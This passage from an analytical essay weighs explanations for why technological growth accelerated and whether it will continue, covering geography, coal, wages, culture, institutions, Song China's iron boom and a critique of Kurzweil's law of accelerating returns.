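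Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measure a region's political unity by squaring each state's share of the land and adding up the squares. A region with one state scores 1, and a region split equally among five states scores 0.2. China's average score across 30 simulations passed 0.5 after about 1,500 years and approached 1 by the end, while Europe's stayed around 0.2.

The location of the mountains matters more than their number. China's mountains are mostly in the south and west, away from the fertile northern plain, while the Alps and Pyrenees separate Europe's productive regions from each other. In the simulation, removing every obstacle let Europe unify a few centuries after China, and making all land equally fertile changed very little. The difference between Europe and China disappeared only when the simulation included both changes.

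The simulation supports Diamond's claim about political division, although it produces nothing like the Mongol Empire, and states form faster in the simulated Africa and Americas than they did in reality. But it doesn't include inventions, so it can't show that division sped up invention. China under the Song dynasty had printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. If rivalry between states did speed up European technology, extrapolating that acceleration requires assuming that the rivalry, or a substitute for it, will last.

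### From wood to coal

The historian Wrigley (2010), in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, attributes the break with the past to energy. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants, which fed people and draught animals and provided firewood for households. Wrigley notes in a VoxEU column that people and draught animals supplied about half of England's energy in Tudor times. More energy required more land, and land used to grow firewood couldn't also grow wheat.

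Coal removed this limit because it contains millions of years of plant growth. By Wrigley's rule of thumb, a ton of coal gives about as much heat as an acre of woodland can supply in a year without shrinking. Britain mined roughly fifteen million tons a year around 1800, which gave as much heat as a forest nearly half the size of England.

England's switch from firewood to coal began long before the steam engine. The blog post *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* attributes the switch to the demand for heat. Using Wrigley's data, it finds that coal overtook firewood in the early seventeenth century and that coal use grew by about 1.7% a year from 1560 to 1800. Wrigley's later book, *The Path to Sustained Growth* (2016), puts coal output in the mid-nineteenth century at 20 times its level in 1700 and 270 times its level in the 1560s. Both figures imply growth of about 2% a year,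 so coal output grew exponentially for nearly three centuries and accelerated only in the weak sense.

Total energy use could still accelerate in the strong sense for a while, because coal made up a growing part of it. The table uses the shares in *Energy Transitions in History* and assumes, for simplicity, that coal grew by 1.7% a year while all other sources stayed constant.

| Year | Coal's share of energy in England and Wales | Growth in total energy use under the assumption |
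|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 10% | 0.2% a year |
| 1660 | 35% | 0.6% a year |
| 1760 | 64% | 1.1% a year |
| 1860 | 93% | 1.6% a year |

The growth rate rises for three hundred years, but it can't exceed 1.7% unless energy from coal starts growing faster or another source takes over. A new source of energy can therefore produce a long acceleration that ends when the switch to it is complete. Someone living in 1860 might have expected the growth rate to go on rising.

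Wrigley's own claims fit this reading. Giberson's *The Industrial Revolution Required More Energy Resources* quotes him as saying that the industrial revolution made exponential growth possible, with output doubling every half-century or less. Exponential growth has a constant rate rather than a rising one. Wrigley also describes the pace of change between 1600 and 1850 as "more often measured than hectic".

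### Coal, cotton and the Yangzi delta

To judge whether England would have stagnated without its abundant coal, we need to compare it with a similar place that lacked coal. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz proposed the Yangzi delta, the region around present-day Shanghai. He argued that in the eighteenth century it had markets, crafts and living standards comparable to England's, and that both places were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre.

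Pomeranz thinks two pieces of luck let Britain escape. One was having coal close to its workshops and to water transport. China's largest deposits were in the north, far from the delta. Chinese mines were also dry, and their main danger was fire, whereas British mines flooded, which gave people a reason to build steam pumps. The early pumps burned so much coal that they were practical almost nowhere except at coal mines, where fuel was nearly free.

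Britain also benefited from land in the Americas, where enslaved people grew much of its cotton and sugar. Pomeranz estimated that replacing the cotton Britain imported in 1830 with wool would have taken 23 million acres of sheep pasture, about 70% of England's area.

The timing is a problem for the second half of this argument. Most of the cotton arrived after mechanised spinning had begun, so American land can better explain the industry's continued growth than its start. Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Li also estimated in 2018 that by 1750 China was too far behind for even its richest region to match the leading parts of Europe. The timing fits coal better, since coal already supplied 64% of energy in England and Wales by 1760. Still, having plenty of coal was not enough for northern China to industrialise.

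### Did high wages pay for the machines?

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen argues that Britain had unusually high wages and cheap energy, so machines that saved labour and burned coal were worth inventing there and not elsewhere.

Suppose making a batch of cloth by hand takes ten days of work. The first machine cuts this to four days, but costs 4 shillings per batch to own and burns two units of coal. An improved machine costs half as much and burns half the coal.

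| | High wages, cheap coal | Low wages, expensive coal |
|---|---|---|
| Wage per day | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Price of a unit of coal | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Cost by hand | 15.00 | 7.50 |
| Cost with the first machine | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| Cost with the improved machine | 8.50 | 7.00 |

The first machine saves money only in the high-wage country, so engineers work on it there. Their improvements eventually make it worth using in the low-wage country too. Allen calculated that an early spinning machine, the jenny, earned a return of nearly 40% a year in England, under 3% in France and a negative return in India.

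This mechanism includes some feedback, since machines can raise wages and higher wages are a reason to invent more machines. But that incentive depends on relative prices, so it weakens if energy becomes expensive or wages fall, whatever the level of technology.

The economists Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr (whose own explanation is mainly cultural) and Cormac Ó Gráda dispute Allen's account in "Precocious Albion" (2014). They argue that English workers were better fed, stronger and more skilled than French ones, and earned more because they produced more. If workers in the high-wage country get twice as much done in a day, the batch takes five days and costs 7.50 by hand, but takes two days and costs 8.00 with the first machine, so the machine no longer saves money.

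Their second paper, "The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution" (2023), compares English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew in counties that started with low wages and many workers with mechanical skills, and closeness to coal explained little about where it grew.

Allen had answered an earlier critic, Jane Humphries, in "The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution: A Restatement" (2015). He presented evidence that women and children shared in the high wages, and that a rise in women's pay around 1700 had made spinning machines much more profitable. His supporters can also reply that his claim is about countries, so comparing counties doesn't test it. In the example, the first machine saves money wherever coal is cheap and the daily wage is above 0.83 shillings. If the wage is 1.20 shillings in a northern county and 1.50 in a southern one, the machine saves money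 in both, and a mill owner will build in the north, where cloth costs 9.80 shillings instead of 11.00.

That answers the finding on wages quite well, but it doesn't explain why mechanical skills predicted industry so strongly or address the claim that English workers were simply more productive.

The finding on coal seems to conflict with "Coal and the European Industrial Revolution" (2021), in which Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke compared the growth of European cities near and far from coalfields. Because people may have looked harder for coal near growing cities, Fernihough and O'Rourke also used the location of rocks from the Carboniferous period, when most of Europe's coal formed. From 1800, cities near coal grew much faster. They estimate that coal accounts for at least 60% of the growth of European city populations from 1750 to 1900, and the effect remains when they leave out Britain.

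Both results could be right. Rivers, canals and coastal ships carried coal to much of England, so distance from a mine mattered less there than across Europe. The European study also runs to 1900, by which time steam power was far more common than in the 1830s. Large-scale industrialisation in a European region may have depended on coal, even if skills explain why some English counties industrialised before others.

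### What comes after coal

Wrigley points out in *The Path to Sustained Growth* that coal is a stock rather than a flow, so every ton mined leaves less for later. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that if British coal consumption kept growing by 3.5% a year, it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2.6 billion in 1961. He gave the figure to show that such growth was impossible. British output peaked in 1913 at less than 300 million tons, and the country closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

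The British economy kept growing because oil, gas and other sources replaced coal. Growth can therefore continue past the limits of one fuel, but it did so here only because a substitute was available, which no one could have predicted from the coal figures.

Energy use per person in the United States rose until the 1970s and has since fallen by about a fifth. Productivity growth slowed at about the same time. A resource theorist would expect both changes if the gains from fossil fuels were running out. But energy use also fell because machines became more efficient and factories moved abroad, so the timing alone is weak evidence for the resource explanation.

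Energy use is still far below its physical limit. Sunlight reaching the Earth's surface carries several thousand times as much energy as people use, and energy use growing at 1.7% a year would take about 500 years to reach that amount. In this century, the supply of materials and how fast people can build power plants and grids are more likely to limit growth.

### Morris's index of social development

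The historian Ian Morris accepts both geographic explanations and long-run acceleration. In *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), he scores the most advanced region of the West and of the East from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE on four traits: energy use per person, the size of the largest city, the capacity to make war, and information technology. On each trait, the highest value in 2000 earns 250 points, and other values earn points in proportion. For city size, Tokyo earns 250 points for its 26.7 million people, so ancient Rome earns a little over 9 for its population of about a million.

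Rome scored about 43 points, and the West did not clearly pass that score until the eighteenth century. The West's score then rose to about 170 in 1900 and 906 in 2000. The seventeen centuries without lasting progress fit a late jump better than smooth hyperbolic growth.

Morris argues that geography determines which region leads, but that new technology changes which locations are useful. Britain's position on the Atlantic was a disadvantage when the richest markets were around the Mediterranean, and became an advantage once ships could cross the ocean. So leadership can move between regions while the overall trend continues.

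Morris projected future scores by extending the growth of the twentieth century. The West's score rose by 1.7% a year in that century, and at that rate it would reach 5,000 points around 2103, when the East would catch up. This exponential extrapolation depends on the chosen century, since growth at the average rate between Rome and 1700 would leave the score almost unchanged. If the four traits shared the 5,000 points equally, the largest city would have more than 130 million people. Morris takes the projection as a sign that the future will bring either a transformation of humanity or a collapse, rather than as an ordinary forecast.

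Morris took the same view in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*. He concedes that growth in industrial economies seems to have slowed, but says the effects of the newest technologies have not yet shown up and are "about to hit us in a big way". He dismisses a future in which people stay much as they are, partly because limited resources rule out business as usual. He compares the arrival of machine intelligence to a more intelligent species replacing an older one, and doubts that people can stop it.

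The comparison with evolution is the weakest part of his case. Apes with bigger brains replaced others, but this took hundreds of thousands of years and is little help in predicting how soon machines might do the same. His index doesn't help either, because it doesn't measure intelligence. It would rise if people simply used more energy and built larger cities.

Morris's long view also includes many reversals. About 34,000 years ago, people at Sungir, near Moscow, buried their dead with thousands of carved beads, in graves that look like those of chiefs. Many archaeologists think that unusually rich local resources let a few people gain power, but that such societies could not keep growing without farming. Around 1200 BCE, states collapsed across the eastern Mediterranean, and recovery took centuries.

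According to Morris, each low point has been higher than the last, and later societies have recovered faster because a collapse never covered the whole planet. But he also says the world is moving from thousands of separate local experiments towards a single global one. If that one failed, no outside region could restart growth, and past recoveries would be a poor guide to what would follow.

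## Explanations from culture and institutions

Northern China had plenty of coal but did not industrialise, and early English industry grew mainly in counties whose workers had mechanical skills. Because of cases like these, many historians consider what people knew, what they admired and what their rulers let them do, as well as land and fuel.

### Knowing why and knowing how

The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes two kinds of useful knowledge. Propositional knowledge explains why something works, for example that air has weight and so pushes into a vacuum. Prescriptive knowledge tells people how to make something work, such as how to build a pump. Mokyr developed his theory in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) and *A Culture of Growth* (2016):

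1. For most of history, craftsmen knew that a technique worked but not why. They improved it by trial and error and soon ran out of improvements.
2. From the sixteenth century, scholars all over Europe wrote to each other and published their results. They earned their reputations by publishing, so it paid to share discoveries.
3. Francis Bacon persuaded many of them that knowledge should improve everyday life, and Isaac Newton's success suggested that people could understand nature. An educated minority came to believe in progress.
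4. In the eighteenth century, scholars and craftsmen increasingly used each other's work. Theory improved machines, and machines gave theorists better instruments and new puzzles.
5. Britain went first because it had many craftsmen who could build what inventors described, and because its Parliament made it harder for threatened groups to block change.

A technique is hard to improve or even defend when no one knows why it works. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, who found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands. He couldn't say why, and his idea might have caught on sooner if he had known about bacteria.

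Mokyr received half of the 2025 economics prize for identifying what sustained growth requires. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their 1992 model of creative destruction, in which a firm takes a market from its current leader through research and later loses it to the next innovator. If each innovation improves a product by 10% and a new one arrives every five years on average, growth is 1.9% a year, and it stays at that rate as long as the same research effort keeps producing 10% improvements. Bloom and colleagues measured a decline in research productivity, which suggests that the same effort does not keep producing improvements of that size.

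The prize was for explaining sustained rather than accelerating growth. The Nobel summary describes growth in Britain and Sweden over the last two centuries as remarkably stable, at around 1.5% a year, which is acceleration only in the weak sense. Mokyr's theory explains why growth rose from almost nothing to a steady rate, but gives no particular reason for the rate to keep rising.

### Looking for the feedback in old books

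No one recorded how much eighteenth-century pump-makers learned from physicists. In *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, Koschnick (2025) looked for evidence of this kind of influence in about 300,000 English publication titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. The titles were long enough to analyze because publishers used them as summaries, averaging about 55 words.

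Koschnick used a language model adapted to historical English to measure how similar the texts were. He scored innovation much as the 2021 study of breakthrough patents did, by comparing each title with earlier and later work in its field. He then tested whether technical titles that drew more on new science were more innovative than other technical titles from the same year, and ran the same test in the other direction, from technology to science.

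Before 1720, technical works that drew on science were less innovative than other technical works. Some described schemes that made no economic sense, such as melting metal with a burning glass. From around 1740, technical works that borrowed more from science were more innovative, as were scientific works that borrowed more from technology. By 1760–1779, twice as much borrowing from science was associated with 10.6% more innovation in technical works, and twice as much borrowing from technology with 8.3% more in scientific works. Borrowing from fields such as poetry and drama showed no such pattern.

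The timing matches Mokyr's prediction, though the results are associations and the measure of innovation is noisy. For 1720–1799, the raw correlation between a patent's innovation score and how often later writers cited it was only 0.02. Koschnick also found no significant effect in textiles, the most famous industry of the Industrial Revolution.

Feedback this weak would not be enough for acceleration in the strong sense. Koschnick's figures compare individual titles and are not growth rates, but if they held for whole fields, doubling the flow of technical knowledge into science would make science 8.3% more innovative. If the flow of scientific knowledge into technology then rose by 8.3%, technology would become less than 1% more innovative, and the next round would add almost nothing.

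### Subscribers to the Encyclopédie

Mokyr thinks a small educated minority mattered more than the skills of the average worker. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, tested this with sales of the *Encyclopédie*, a French collection of scientific and technical knowledge. One of its publishers secretly kept a list of 7,081 subscriptions in France to the cheaper edition of 1777–79, which still cost a carpenter about 26 weeks' wages.

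Squicciarini and Voigtländer matched the subscriber list to 193 French cities, 85 of which had subscribers. Between 1750 and 1850, as France industrialised, cities with subscribers grew by about 67% and the others by 30%. Large cities are more likely to have at least one subscriber, so they also compared cities of similar size, in some tests only with others nearby. Cities with subscribers still outgrew the others by 16% to 28% over the century. Between 1700 and 1750 there was no significant difference in growth.

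Places with higher literacy had taller soldiers, a sign of better living standards, both before and after 1750, but their cities did not grow faster. In a survey of more than 14,000 firms in the 1840s, regions with many subscribers had more productive firms in innovative industries, but not in old-fashioned ones.

This is good evidence that an interest in science helped a city to industrialise once there was new technology to adopt. It is weaker evidence about why the technology appeared. Squicciarini and Voigtländer note that France was arguably ahead of Britain in theory but lacked craftsmen, and that French firms brought in thousands of British workers.

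### Dignity, networks and losers

The economist Deirdre McCloskey puts more weight on what ordinary people thought of merchants and inventors. In *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010), she points out that income per person has risen at least sixteenfold in countries such as Britain since about 1800. Moving every worker and every acre to its best use might double output once, so the gains from trade, saving and secure property are too small to explain the rise, and most of these had existed elsewhere for centuries. She argues that people in north-western Europe began to talk about trade and tinkering as respectable, and that many more people tried them as a result. For example, calling a man "honest" in Shakespeare's time often meant that he was honourable in the aristocratic sense, but by 1800 it usually meant that he told the truth and paid his debts.

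McCloskey is right that the size of the rise rules out many explanations. But she arrives at her own, respect for merchants, by eliminating the others, and it is hard to say how much respect it would take to produce a sixteenfold rise.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that inventions come from large groups of people who learn from each other. *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) compares two imaginary populations. In the first, one person in ten works out an invention alone, but everyone has only one friend to learn from. In the second, only one in a thousand works it out, but everyone has ten friends. Each friend who has the invention passes it on half the time.

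If *p* is the share of the first population that ends up with the invention, then

*p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5*p*

which gives 18%. In the second population, a person misses out only by failing to invent it and also failing to learn it from any of ten friends. The share there is 99.9%, although its members are a hundred times worse at inventing.

On this account, roads, printing and cities speed up innovation by connecting people, an effect that explanations based only on population size leave out. The account also implies a limit, because once nearly everyone is in contact with everyone else, better connections can't add much more.

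Institutional explanations concern whether an inventor will be allowed to profit. In "Constitutions and Commitment" (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that after the revolution of 1688, Parliament could stop English kings from seizing property or defaulting on debts. The government borrowed at 14% in the early 1690s and at about 3% by the 1730s. But the economic historian Gregory Clark found that returns on private land and loans did not change around 1688, which suggests that private property had already been fairly safe.

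The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson stress that people who would lose from an invention may be powerful enough to stop it. *Why Nations Fail* (2012) tells how Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would put her subjects out of work. In 1812, by contrast, the British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, textile workers who were smashing machines. Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that rulers block innovation mainly when they are insecure, because rulers with nothing to fear can allow it and those with strong rivals need it to keep up.

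These arguments explain why people in one country use inventions that people in another suppress. They give little reason to expect acceleration to continue, since a court that already enforces nearly every contract can't improve much further. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) says that gains from trade and from better institutions both run into diminishing returns, but that it is more controversial whether technology does too.

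### Did the culture come first?

The obvious objection to cultural explanations is that growing wealth and the sight of new machines will themselves lead people to believe in progress. To find out when this belief emerged in England, *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) analysed the words in 264,443 works printed there between 1500 and 1900. The languages of science and religion separated from the mid-eighteenth century. Works that combined science with political economy became more oriented towards progress during the Enlightenment, and works that used the language of industry were more progress-oriented from the eighteenth century on.

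An earlier version, *Enlightenment ideals and belief in progress* (2023), used 173,031 works and dated both the split from religion and the optimism of industrial works to the seventeenth century. The newer version's later dates are less helpful to the cultural explanation, because if Bouscasse and colleagues are right that English productivity began to rise around 1600, the rise came before these cultural changes. Mokyr can reply that growth before 1750 was slow and might have stopped, and that a theory needs to explain why it continued.

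The French evidence holds up better against this objection. The subscriptions date from the late 1770s, after growth had begun, so Squicciarini and Voigtländer also tested whether cities that had a scientific society before 1750 grew faster, and they did. The number of subscribers was not simply a measure of wealth, since neither total book sales nor the number of noble families predicted growth. Still, Squicciarini and Voigtländer call educated elites only a proximate cause, which may itself result from geography, institutions or an older culture.

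Mokyr attributes this culture partly to Europe's division into rival states. *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), which he wrote with Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini, goes back much further. According to Stanford FSI's page on the book, it traces the gap between Europe and China to two kinds of organisation, the clan and the corporation. Chinese people cooperated mainly with relatives, while Europeans joined with strangers to set up guilds, universities and self-governing towns.

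Guilds and universities existed by the twelfth century, so they can't explain by themselves why growth took off five or six hundred years later. A cultural or institutional change in the eighteenth century fits the timing better, but growth could have caused it. Causation probably ran both ways, since wealth from early industry paid for more schools, societies and journals. If so, the take-off depended on several things happening together.

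### Iron in Song China

Earlier periods of rapid growth had ended. The sociologist Jack Goldstone called them efflorescences in a 2002 article, "Efflorescences and Economic Growth in World History". In an efflorescence, population and output rise quickly for a few generations, usually along with new institutions and a flowering of culture, and then level off or fall. Goldstone thought efflorescences were fairly common, and that Britain's might have ended like the others without the steam engine and the scientific engineering that developed alongside it.

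China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) is the most impressive case. According to Esoteric Revue's *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2026), which quotes the book by Greif, Mokyr and Tabellini, the capital, Kaifeng, had a million inhabitants, and China's population grew by about 0.87% a year, fast enough to double in 80 years. Von Foerster's formula gives only 0.1% a year for the world at that time.

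Printing spread too. In the tenth century, printers carved the whole Buddhist canon onto about 130,000 wooden blocks, and in the 1040s a craftsman called Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay, four centuries before Gutenberg. Ironmasters short of charcoal learned to smelt with coke, which is made from coal.

In the 1960s, the historian Robert Hartwell estimated how much iron they made. The last column of the table shows a hyperbolic formula fitted to his four figures.

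| Year | Iron output (tons) | Yearly growth since previous date | 4.1 million/(1111 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 806 | 13,500 | – | 13,400 |
| 998 | 32,500 | 0.5% | 36,300 |
| 1064 | 90,400 | 1.6% | 87,200 |
| 1078 | 125,000 | 2.3% | 124,200 |

Britain did not make that much iron until the 1790s. On these figures, Chinese output accelerated in the strong sense for more than 250 years, and the formula fits each figure to within 12%. A forecaster in 1078 could have used it to predict that output would become infinite in 1111. In 1127 the Jurchen, invaders from Manchuria, captured Kaifeng and took over the north, where the great ironworks were.

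Four points are not many, and Hartwell's figures may be wrong. He estimated total output from the iron that the government collected, but Donald Wagner, a historian of Chinese metallurgy, objects that nobody knows what share of the total this was. If officials became better at collecting iron, some of the apparent acceleration did not happen.

Historians also disagree about what ended the boom. The Jurchen conquest ruined Kaifeng, the iron industry's main market, but the Song dynasty kept the south, which prospered from sea trade and paper money until the Mongols finished conquering it in 1279. The first Ming emperor then banned private overseas trade in 1371. Mark Elvin's *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973) argues that no second boom followed because farming was already so productive, and labour so cheap, that machines offered little gain. This explanation fits the crowded eighteenth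 century better than the fourteenth, when war and disease had emptied much of the land. Greif, Mokyr and Tabellini blame the clan and a state that could impose one orthodoxy. By 1850, according to The Common Reader's *Why Europe got rich, and China didn't*, Chinese GDP per person was a fifth of Britain's.

The choice between these explanations matters for forecasting. If invasion ended the boom, a forecaster can treat the invasion as a random shock. If growth ran out because of how Chinese society worked, then acceleration can also end for reasons internal to a society.

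The Dutch Republic is a clearer example of growth that ended for internal reasons. Between about 1580 and 1670, the Dutch became the richest people in Europe. They sawed timber with windmills and built cheap cargo ships that needed small crews. They also had secure property, a free press by the standards of the time and the respect for merchants that McCloskey emphasises. After about 1670, average income stayed high but hardly grew for more than a century. Wars and foreign tariffs hurt, but no one conquered the country until 1795. The Dutch had all the conditions that these theories emphasise, but those conditions were not enough to sustain growth.

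### Local dips in a world trend?

These cases show that technological change doesn't accelerate in every society, but a law of acceleration could still hold for the world as a whole if, as Morris argues, the lead passes to another region. Mokyr calls the usual pattern Cardwell's law, after the historian Donald Cardwell, who noticed that no country stays highly inventive for long. Europe kept advancing anyway because leadership moved from Italy to the Netherlands and then to Britain.

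This reply works only if knowledge spreads. Paper and gunpowder did spread from China to Europe, and the compass probably did too. But Abraham Darby, who smelted iron with coke in England in 1709, seems to have known nothing of the Song ironmasters who had done it more than six centuries earlier.

The regions that faltered were also large. Around the year 1000 China had perhaps a third of the world's people, so a slump there affected the global trend. In McEvedy and Jones's estimates, world population fell from 360 million in 1200 to 350 million in 1400, after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Von Foerster's formula gives a rise of about 30% over the same period. A trend that can pause for two centuries is no use for predicting what will happen by 2050, even if it holds over ten thousand years.

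### What could stop it now

If acceleration depends on habits and institutions, step 3 of the argument needs to add that acceleration will continue only as long as people keep sharing results, funding research and letting newcomers displace established firms. They could stop accidentally or deliberately, though competition between countries would make a deliberate stop harder. The Nobel summary warns that sustained growth "cannot be taken for granted" and lists threats including dominant companies, limits on academic freedom and the division of knowledge into regional blocs.

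Kulke (2026) reports in *The Optimistic Economist* that Mokyr thinks the future looks bright. One reason for hope is that knowledge is now much harder to lose. In the 1090s the Song official Su Song built a water-driven astronomical clock in Kaifeng. The Jurchen carried it off in 1127, and the southern court failed to build another, even though Su Song had left a detailed description. Today almost any technical document exists in thousands of copies, and several countries have engineers who can use it.

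People can still lose skills that nobody wrote down. In the 2000s, American nuclear weapons plants struggled for years to remake a material codenamed Fogbank, because they had kept few records and most of the people who made it in the 1980s were gone. But they eventually succeeded, and a collapse in one country today would probably destroy far less knowledge than the fall of Kaifeng did.

That makes a return to the technology of an earlier century unlikely. It does much less to sustain the growth rate, which depends on the knowledge people add each year. Dutch growth stopped after 1670 even though the Dutch forgot very little.

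## Why the trend is expected to continue

Growth in Song China and the Dutch Republic ended, so anyone who expects technological change to keep accelerating needs a reason to think the present is different. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known attempt to give one.

### The law in Kurzweil's terms

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, because in both, the products of one stage help create the next. DNA stored a record of designs that had worked, so later evolution could build on them. Engineers now use computers to design better computers. Kurzweil argues that this feedback makes progress exponential. He adds that as a technology becomes cheaper and more effective, people spend more on developing it, so the percentage growth rate itself rises.

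Kurzweil accepts that no single method can improve forever. Each one follows an S-curve, and when it approaches its limit, another takes over. Computing has used five methods: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to end by 2019, and three-dimensional computing to come next.

The shift from one technology to the next usually starts early. Kurzweil (2020) explains that research money moves to the alternatives while the old method is still maturing. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By about 1960, their replacement, the transistor, already had a market in portable radios.

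Successive S-curves add up to an exponential only if new methods arrive soon enough and improve performance enough. If each method lasts 20 years and multiplies performance by 1,000, performance doubles about every two years in the long run. If the next method also lasts 20 years but brings only a 30-fold improvement, the doubling time rises to about four years. Acceleration in the strong sense requires each new method to bring a bigger improvement than the last, or to arrive sooner. An S-curve doesn't determine when the next one will begin. For example, no faster successor to the jet airliner has lasted.

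### What the equations assume

Kurzweil set out the mathematics in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). It uses *V* for computing power per dollar and *W* for the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, and begins with two assumptions:

*V* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*<sub>2</sub>*V*

Twice as much knowledge gives computers that are twice as good, and these add knowledge twice as fast. Combining the two relationships gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>*W*, where *W* is knowledge and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are constants. Knowledge therefore grows at a constant percentage rate, so better tools alone produce acceleration only in the weak sense.

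To get more, Kurzweil adds the resources that people spend on computation and assumes that these grow exponentially:

d*W*/d*t* = *c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>3</sub>e<sup>*c*<sub>4</sub>*t*</sup>*W*

The percentage growth rate is everything in front of *W*, and it now rises exponentially. If it starts at 10% a year and resources double every decade, it reaches 20% after ten years and 40% after twenty. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential.

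All of the strong acceleration here comes from the growth in spending, which the equations take as given. Kurzweil put spending on computation at about $1 trillion a year in 2005, when the world economy was worth roughly $50 trillion. If that spending grew by 10% a year and the economy by 3%, computation would take up the whole economy in about 60 years.

The equations also assume that research stays equally productive, or φ = 1 in the notation of the first section. If φ is below 1, as falling research productivity suggests, the same growth in resources makes knowledge grow only exponentially in the long run. For example, if φ is 0.5 and resources grow by 5% a year, the growth rate of knowledge settles at 10% a year.

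Kurzweil also derives the double exponential from a network effect. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that a network's value rises with the square of its number of users. Kurzweil thinks this overstates the value, because the internet doesn't become twice as valuable to him when it doubles in size. He takes the value to each user to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of users. Applied to knowledge, *W*, his rule gives a double exponential, while Metcalfe's would give d*W*/d*t* = *W*<sup>2</sup>, so that knowledge would reach infinity at a finite date.

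| Yearly gain in knowledge | Resulting growth | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to *W* | exponential | no |
| Proportional to *W* times exponentially growing resources | double exponential | no |
| *W* + *W* ln *W* | double exponential | no |
| *W*<sup>*a*</sup>, with *a* above 1 | hyperbolic | yes |
| *C*<sup>*W*</sup>, with *C* above 1 | slow at first, then explosive | yes |

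Kurzweil rejects the infinite cases because matter and energy seem to be finite and because a double exponential fits the data so far. But a small change in the exponent can turn finite growth into infinite growth. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) starts with one unit of knowledge and varies the exponent *a*. Knowledge becomes infinite at time 1 when *a* is 2, at time 10 when *a* is 1.1, and at time 100 when *a* is 1.01. No historical record is accurate enough to distinguish an exponent of 1.01 from an exponent of 1, which keeps growth finite.

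Kurzweil's fit to twentieth-century computers makes a prediction that we can check. In calculations per second per $1,000, it is

10<sup>6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11</sup>

The formula implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. It also implies that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599 (a little under $1,000 at 2000 prices), does about 83 trillion standard calculations a second. That is roughly a hundredth of the predicted figure, and the formula gives that level for 2016. AI programs can use less precise arithmetic, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

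If the formula was right for 2000, the doubling time should since have fallen from 1.2 years to less than one. Instead, it has averaged about 1.5 years. Computing has kept improving very fast, but its growth rate seems to have stopped rising.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

The claim that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress rests on simpler arithmetic. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the rate of technical progress was doubling about every decade. Suppose each decade counts at the rate it ends with. The first decade ends at twice the rate of 2000, so it brings 20 years of progress. The second brings 40 and the tenth brings 10,240. The total is

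10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The same method gives Kurzweil's other figures. A century of progress takes 25 years (20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and half of the third decade's 80). The first 90 years bring 10,220 years of progress, close to the 10,000 in the Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks.

Counting each decade at its closing rate overstates the total, because progress reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If the rate rises continuously, the total is the integral of 2<sup>*t*/10</sup> from 0 to 100, or (10/ln 2) × 1,023, which is about 14,800 years of progress at the starting rate. The first 100 years' worth then takes about 30 years instead of 25.

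The choice of doubling time matters far more than this correction:

| Time for the rate of progress to double | Years of progress in a century, at the starting rate |
|---|---|
| 7 years | about 200,000 |
| 10 years | 14,800 |
| 15 years | 2,200 |
| 20 years | 890 |
| 35 years | 320 |
| Never | 100 |

The result is therefore the assumption in another form. So is Kurzweil's statement that the twenty-first century will see almost a thousand times as much change as the twentieth, since a rate of change that doubles every decade increases 1,024-fold in a century.

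Kurzweil bases his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade on how quickly major innovations have replaced one another, but he has no unit for adding up progress across centuries. If the rate had doubled every decade since 2000, progress would now be about six times as fast. US total factor productivity is growing at about the same rate as in the 1990s, and measurement error is unlikely to account for a sixfold difference.

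The calculation also keeps the doubling time at ten years, so it leaves out the strong acceleration that Kurzweil claims elsewhere. The historian Bess overlooks this in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* when he argues that the reasoning becomes absurd. He takes Kurzweil to mean that progress doubles in fourteen years, then in another seven, and so on. If each interval were half the last, they would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But when the rate doubles every decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals shrink too slowly to have a finite sum, so progress never becomes infinite.

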